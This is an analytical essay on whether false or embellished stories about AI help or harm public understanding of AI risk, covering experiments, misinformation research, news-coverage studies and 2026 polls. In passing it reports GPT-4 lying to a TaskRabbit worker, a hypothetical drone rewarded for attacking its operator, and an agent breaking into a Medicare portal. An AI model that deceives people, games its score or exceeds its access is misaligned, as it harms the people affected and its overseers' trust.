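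In April 2018 more than 150 European experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against the proposal. They argued that humans direct a corporation, so it is a poor model for a robot that supposedly acts by itself. They also complained that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that science fiction and sensational press announcements had distorted its view. They had some grounds for the complaint about science fiction, since the resolution's opening lines mention Frankenstein's monster and the golem of Prague. But the resolution's main argument doesn't depend on fiction. It is Matthias's argument that nobody can fully predict a robot that learns.

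The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. When California's Senate Judiciary Committee considered AB 316, it quoted a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy that personhood might let the people and companies that profited from AI avoid liability for the harm it does.

In the United States, Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Both laws apparently targeted mainly the campaign to give legal rights to natural features such as Utah's Great Salt Lake, and neither seems to have been a response to stories about AI. Idaho's law also covers animals and "environmental elements", and Utah's covers bodies of water, plants, the weather and astronomical objects. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 is aimed specifically at AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient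 and prevent them from marrying, owning property or running a company.

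## Whether false stories help or harm public understanding of AI risk

Lawmakers in Europe and California mentioned fictional or embellished machines, but their legal arguments didn't depend on those examples. False stories could matter more through their effect on the public, and people disagree about whether that effect is good or bad. They disagree partly because they confuse how worried the public is about AI with how accurate the public's beliefs about it are.

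A story can make people more worried about a danger, by making it seem more likely or more serious, while making them less accurate about what happened, why it happened and what would prevent it. Here are four conclusions someone might draw from the false story that an Air Force drone killed its operator.

| Conclusion | Worry | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A drone came to resent its operator and attacked | High | Low |
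| Nobody ran the test, but a badly designed score could reward such an attack | High | High |
| Nobody ran the test, and engineers would probably catch such a fault before arming the system | Low | High on the facts, though the forecast is debatable |
| The story was false, so AI systems don't do things that their designers never intended | Low | Low |

A poll that measures only how concerned people are can't distinguish between the first two conclusions. Nearly all the available evidence comes from polls of this kind.

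### The case for false stories, and the case against

The main argument that false stories help is that they draw attention. Few people will ever read a paper on reward hacking, but many heard the drone story. The story also describes a real type of failure, so some listeners presumably came away believing something true. But their belief rests on an event that never happened. When they find out, they lose their reason for holding it, unless someone has explained reward hacking to them in the meantime.

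Critics say false stories about AI teach people to look for malice or an awakening mind, when the actual problem is usually a badly specified goal or too much access. They also argue that people who feel fooled will dismiss the next warning, even if it is true. Others worry that the stories might lead legislators to regulate the wrong thing, or might distract people from harms that AI is already causing.

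*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) also raises a complaint about accountability, quoting Yuval Noah Harari's statement that "we have just encountered an alien intelligence, here on Earth." Humans built these systems, but people have limited responsibility for something they merely encounter. Harari's wording therefore obscures the responsibility of AI developers in general, as the headlines about Grok's apology did for the developers of one chatbot.

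For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed experts who thought the dominant stories about AI kept the public from understanding what it can currently do. One said that superintelligence is very easy to talk about because the books on it contain wonderful stories, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. The experts know the field well, but interviews can only show that they believe the public is distracted.

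A 2023 *Nature* editorial put the complaint more strongly, stating that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." (An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival.) *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial, which it groups with other attempts to push the subject aside or into the distant future. This dispute is really about forecasts rather than rumors. A forecast that AI might one day escape human control could be wrong, but a report of a drone test that never happened misstates a past event. People who object to both forecasts and rumors tend to treat the two objections as one, and most of the research has tested forecasts.

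The complaint about policy has the least support so far. The Facebook and drone stories, for example, don't seem to have led to any law. The other complaints need evidence about readers.

### Whether frightening headlines crowd out other worries

The best test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people in May (half of them British), and 4,800 Americans in June.

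Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines presented AI as a possible catastrophe, another's covered its present harms, and the third's covered its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

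The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with no headlines.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | n/a | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | n/a | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | n/a | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | n/a | +0.36 | +0.07 |

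The asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, a 5 percent threshold would produce three or four "significant" results by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45).

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 6 percent of the scale's length, which is modest but respectable for five headlines. When the June participants answered on a scale from 1 to 10, the effect was weaker and no longer statistically significant after the correction.

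The only sign of distraction came in the May experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower. This difference narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = .051). It disappeared in the June experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

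People can apparently worry about long-term and present AI risks at the same time. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

Questionnaire respondents can easily worry about both, though, because rating one danger highly doesn't limit how highly they can rate the next. Joo's results on blame also depended on whether people gave separate ratings or divided a fixed total. Legislatures have limited time and funders have limited budgets, so existential risk could displace other subjects there even if no voter becomes less concerned about bias. Freire and colleagues note that the Zurich results leave this possibility open. They contrast the results with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues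 that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

The experiments also measured concern rather than accuracy. Nobody knows the correct rating for AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, so the researchers couldn't score the answers. The headlines didn't describe invented events either. Hou and colleagues found that the Doomsday texts they used made readers gloomier about AI, but they also didn't test whether those readers understood it any better.

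### Getting attention without deceiving anyone

Fear alone does not seem to be enough to mobilize the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained action. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. They conclude, from earlier evidence and their own test of messages on 1,063 people, that concern rises when a message is about job loss, damaged relationships or mental health.

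Several of these researchers work for organizations that want the public to get involved, so they were looking for a message that moves people to act rather than one that leaves them well informed. Their argument is still a problem for anyone who defends false stories as a way to get attention, because most of those stories are about machines with hostile intentions, not jobs or relationships. A story could easily get millions of views without making anyone more inclined to act.

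Stories seem to help people imagine harms, and can do so even when everyone knows they are fiction. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared a control group with people who read speculative stories and people who also discussed them interactively. The researchers sorted the harms participants named into 17 types, and 79 percent of the control group's answers fell into just three: worse health, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy.

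The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers of each type. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same variety, which is more intuitive than H.

| Group | Entropy (H) | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
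| Control | 2.329 | 5.0 |
| Read stories | 2.927 | 7.6 |
| Read and discussed stories | 3.701 | 13.0 |

Discussion added more variety than reading did. Some types of harm, such as political and civic ones, came up only among people who had discussed the stories. A wider range of imagined harms isn't necessarily more accurate, since some may never occur. But this is the best evidence for the benefit that defenders of false stories claim, and it came from stories that weren't presented as news. Hamilton could have introduced the drone as a hypothetical and made the same point about scoring rules. He would probably have reached fewer people, and nobody has tested whether they would have learned more.

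### What is left after a correction

Critics worry that false stories linger after somebody debunks them, and also that debunking makes people dismiss real dangers. These worries predict opposite effects on people's concern about AI. Suppose a false story raises someone's concern from 4 out of 10 to 6. If the story lingers, a correction might lower concern only to 5. If the person feels fooled and dismisses the whole subject, concern might fall to 3. Each effect could occur in different people, and somebody could go on half believing the story while trusting its source less, but one person's level of concern can't end up both above and below where it started.

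Psychologists have studied in detail how false information lingers after it is corrected, mostly on topics other than AI. In a classic experiment in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still relied on the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They relied on them much less when the messages also gave another cause, such as arson.

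People seem to prefer a wrong explanation to none, so when a story about AI leaves out the human setup, a correction probably works better if it explains what people did. Readers who are told only that Grok did not really apologize are left wondering where the apology came from. Telling them that a user asked Grok to write it fills that gap. The FAA's account of the router also gave people an alternative explanation, but it came more than two weeks after the rumor.

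Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020). On average, misinformation still had a small influence after it was corrected, with a correlation of about 0.05 in size, where 0 would mean no remaining influence. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fit the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had heard the claim repeatedly, or when the correction came late.

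By these criteria, the drone story was a mixed case. Hamilton took it back, and the Air Force denied it within about a day of its spreading on Twitter, but as a colonel in charge of AI testing, he was a very credible source. The TaskRabbit story was harder to correct. OpenAI had published it, and Harari was still telling it on television more than a year later.

Correcting a rumor is unlikely to strengthen belief in it among people who read the correction, though reporters sometimes worry that it will. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 politically charged issues with more than 10,100 people and did not find this effect on any of them.

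The bigger difficulty is that many people never read it. In an experiment, everyone assigned to see the correction sees it. Outside one:

people who still believe = people who believed × (1 − share reached × share convinced)

Suppose a million people believe a false story, a correction reaches 20 percent of them, and it convinces 90 percent of those it reaches. That leaves 820,000 believers. Convincing everyone it reached would lower the number only to 800,000, while doubling its reach would lower it to 640,000. Judging by this invented example, outlets should put more effort into fixing the original headline, which many people will go on seeing, than into polishing a separate fact-check. Most of the outlets that reported Grok's apology did neither in the first week.

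There is much less evidence on whether false stories lead people to dismiss true warnings. No published experiment appears to have told people a false story about AI, debunked it, and then measured whether they took a true warning less seriously. The nearest evidence comes from tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas of the United States with different rates of false warnings. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths.

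That finding makes it plausible that false alarms about AI also do damage, but the situations differ. Tornado warnings come from one agency, so people can learn how often it is wrong. Stories about AI come from colonels, companies, historians and anonymous accounts, and someone who stops trusting one of them may still trust the rest. People also need to take shelter immediately after a tornado warning, whereas they rarely need to do anything after reading a story about a chatbot. Ignoring the story does no obvious harm until they have to judge a real incident, such as the breach of the Medicare portal.

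### How often the news describes AI as an agent

A single false story might do little harm to a public that mostly reads sober reporting. But if the news constantly describes AI as something that thinks and schemes, each new rumor will fit what people already expect. Three content studies give some idea of how common such language is, though all cover the period around ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, and end by mid-2023.

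*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The number of articles rose from 132 a month before the launch to 842 a month after it. The researchers used software to label AI's role in each sentence and counted the sentences in which AI did something like think, decide or speak.

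Sentences describing AI in human-like terms fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percent of all sentences mentioning AI, partly because a fashion had passed. In the summer of 2022, entertainment sites were publishing pictures of "what AI thinks" celebrities would look like in old age, and this cliché made up more than a fifth of the earlier examples. But AI coverage had grown so much that the number of such sentences still rose from 190 to 1,011, and an ordinary news reader came across them far more often.

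The tone changed more than the grammar. Two people read samples of the sentences that mentioned danger, and judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of them before the launch and about two thirds afterward. Vague threats, which gave no indication of what AI might do, roughly doubled to nearly 30 percent. This vagueness is a problem for accuracy because readers learn that they should be afraid but not what they should be afraid of.

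*Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate that looks much higher. People read 49 articles from the BBC, the New York Times and The Register, and found some human-like description of AI in 88 percent of them. But only 24.5 percent of the individual claims contained such a description, and most of those used terms that engineers use every day, such as "learned" or "predicted". Only 7.3 percent of the claims explicitly described AI as understanding, knowing or saying something.

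The high figure for articles is mostly a matter of length. The articles contained about 15 claims each, and the chance that an article has at least one human-like claim is:

1 − (1 − share of claims that are human-like)^number of claims

With a 24.5 percent share and 15 claims, this comes to about 98 percent if the claims are independent. The real figure is lower because some articles used far more of this language than others.

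None of these percentages measures how many statements are false. One example from Shardlow and colleagues is a sentence about the TaskRabbit test, which says "the system lied" about being visually impaired. The language is human-like, but GPT-4 did write a false excuse. The phrase "a recent US military simulation" contains no human-like language, yet no such simulation took place.

Sanguinetti and Palomo measured something broader, which they call AI anxiety, in 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in Europe and the United States. Their index combines nine features. Some are closely related to rumors, such as whether AI is the subject of the sentence and whether its verb normally describes people. Others, such as question marks, pronouns and easy words, are signs that a headline was written to get clicks. After ChatGPT's launch, the index rose by 10.59 percent overall, but it fell by 6.82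 percent in the five national papers and rose by 61.41 percent in the five regional ones.

The regional figure probably exaggerates the change. Sanguinetti and Palomo give figures for four of the regional papers, which rose by 16, 19, 50 and 59 percent, all less than the figure for the whole group. That can happen when each paper's share of the coverage changes. *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the least anxious headlines of the ten, already covered AI heavily before the launch and only doubled its output afterward. The *Manchester Evening News*, which had the most anxious headlines, published 27 times as many as before. So a good part of the rise seems to come from papers with more anxious headlines producing a larger share of the coverage, in addition to headlines at individual papers becoming more anxious.

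*La Voz de Galicia* also suggests a remedy. Its headlines seldom made AI the subject, and tended to name local people and places and describe things that were already happening. A reporter who has to name the hospital that bought a system will find it harder to write as if the system had arrived by itself.

Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews studies from several countries and finds that most coverage was positive and led by industry, which complicates the idea that the press mainly spreads fear. In Britain in 2018, nearly 60 percent of articles on AI were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023, which found less hype than critics had assumed. The papers did tend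 to present AI as inevitable, which, like Harari's comparison of AI to an alien, can make it seem that nobody chose the technology. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, argued that presenting AI this way served the interests of the large technology companies.

### The polls of September 2026

Americans were worried about AI by the fall of 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that, of 2,140 adults surveyed between September 24 and 28, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on September 30, found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Question wording affects such numbers, but *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*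 (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them.

The two best-known results don't establish that public concern about AI grew during the year, let alone that the rumors caused it to grow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent already held that view in February. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did. Among those with an opinion, the share was 75 percent, compared with about 65 percent in the September poll. The questions differ too much to conclude that concern fell, but the results don't suggest that it rose. Quinnipiac likewise found that views on whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life had changed little since March. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports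 that concern rose.

Even a clear increase would have several possible causes. The September polls followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's testers had disclosed real incidents, and Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to recent warnings about rogue agents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a report on the September 24–28 poll, mentions that leaders of AI companies had also been calling for a slowdown. The reporters spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, which can be explained without any rumor about a scheming chatbot. The November outages can't explain any of these results because they happened later.

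Cause and effect could also be reversed, because people who already fear AI may be the ones who believe and share stories about it. In Bordia and DiFonzo's study of a company facing layoffs, anxious employees passed on a larger share of the rumors they heard.

One Quinnipiac question gives more direct evidence of what people have learned. It asked which worried them more, and 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. If years of stories about plotting machines had taught most Americans that the main danger is the machine's own malice, more of them should have chosen the agents than the humans. The 33 percent are not necessarily misinformed, since an agent can do harm by itself without malice, as the one that broke into the Medicare portal did.

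To find out whether rumors change beliefs, a pollster would have to ask people which stories they have heard, which ones they think are true, and what they think went wrong in each. A better method would be to randomly assign people to read an accurate account of an incident, an embellished version, or an embellished version followed by a correction. The researchers could then ask who had set the system's goal, what access it had, and what would have prevented the harm, and ask again a month later. They could mark these answers right or wrong, which they couldn't do if they asked how worried people were.
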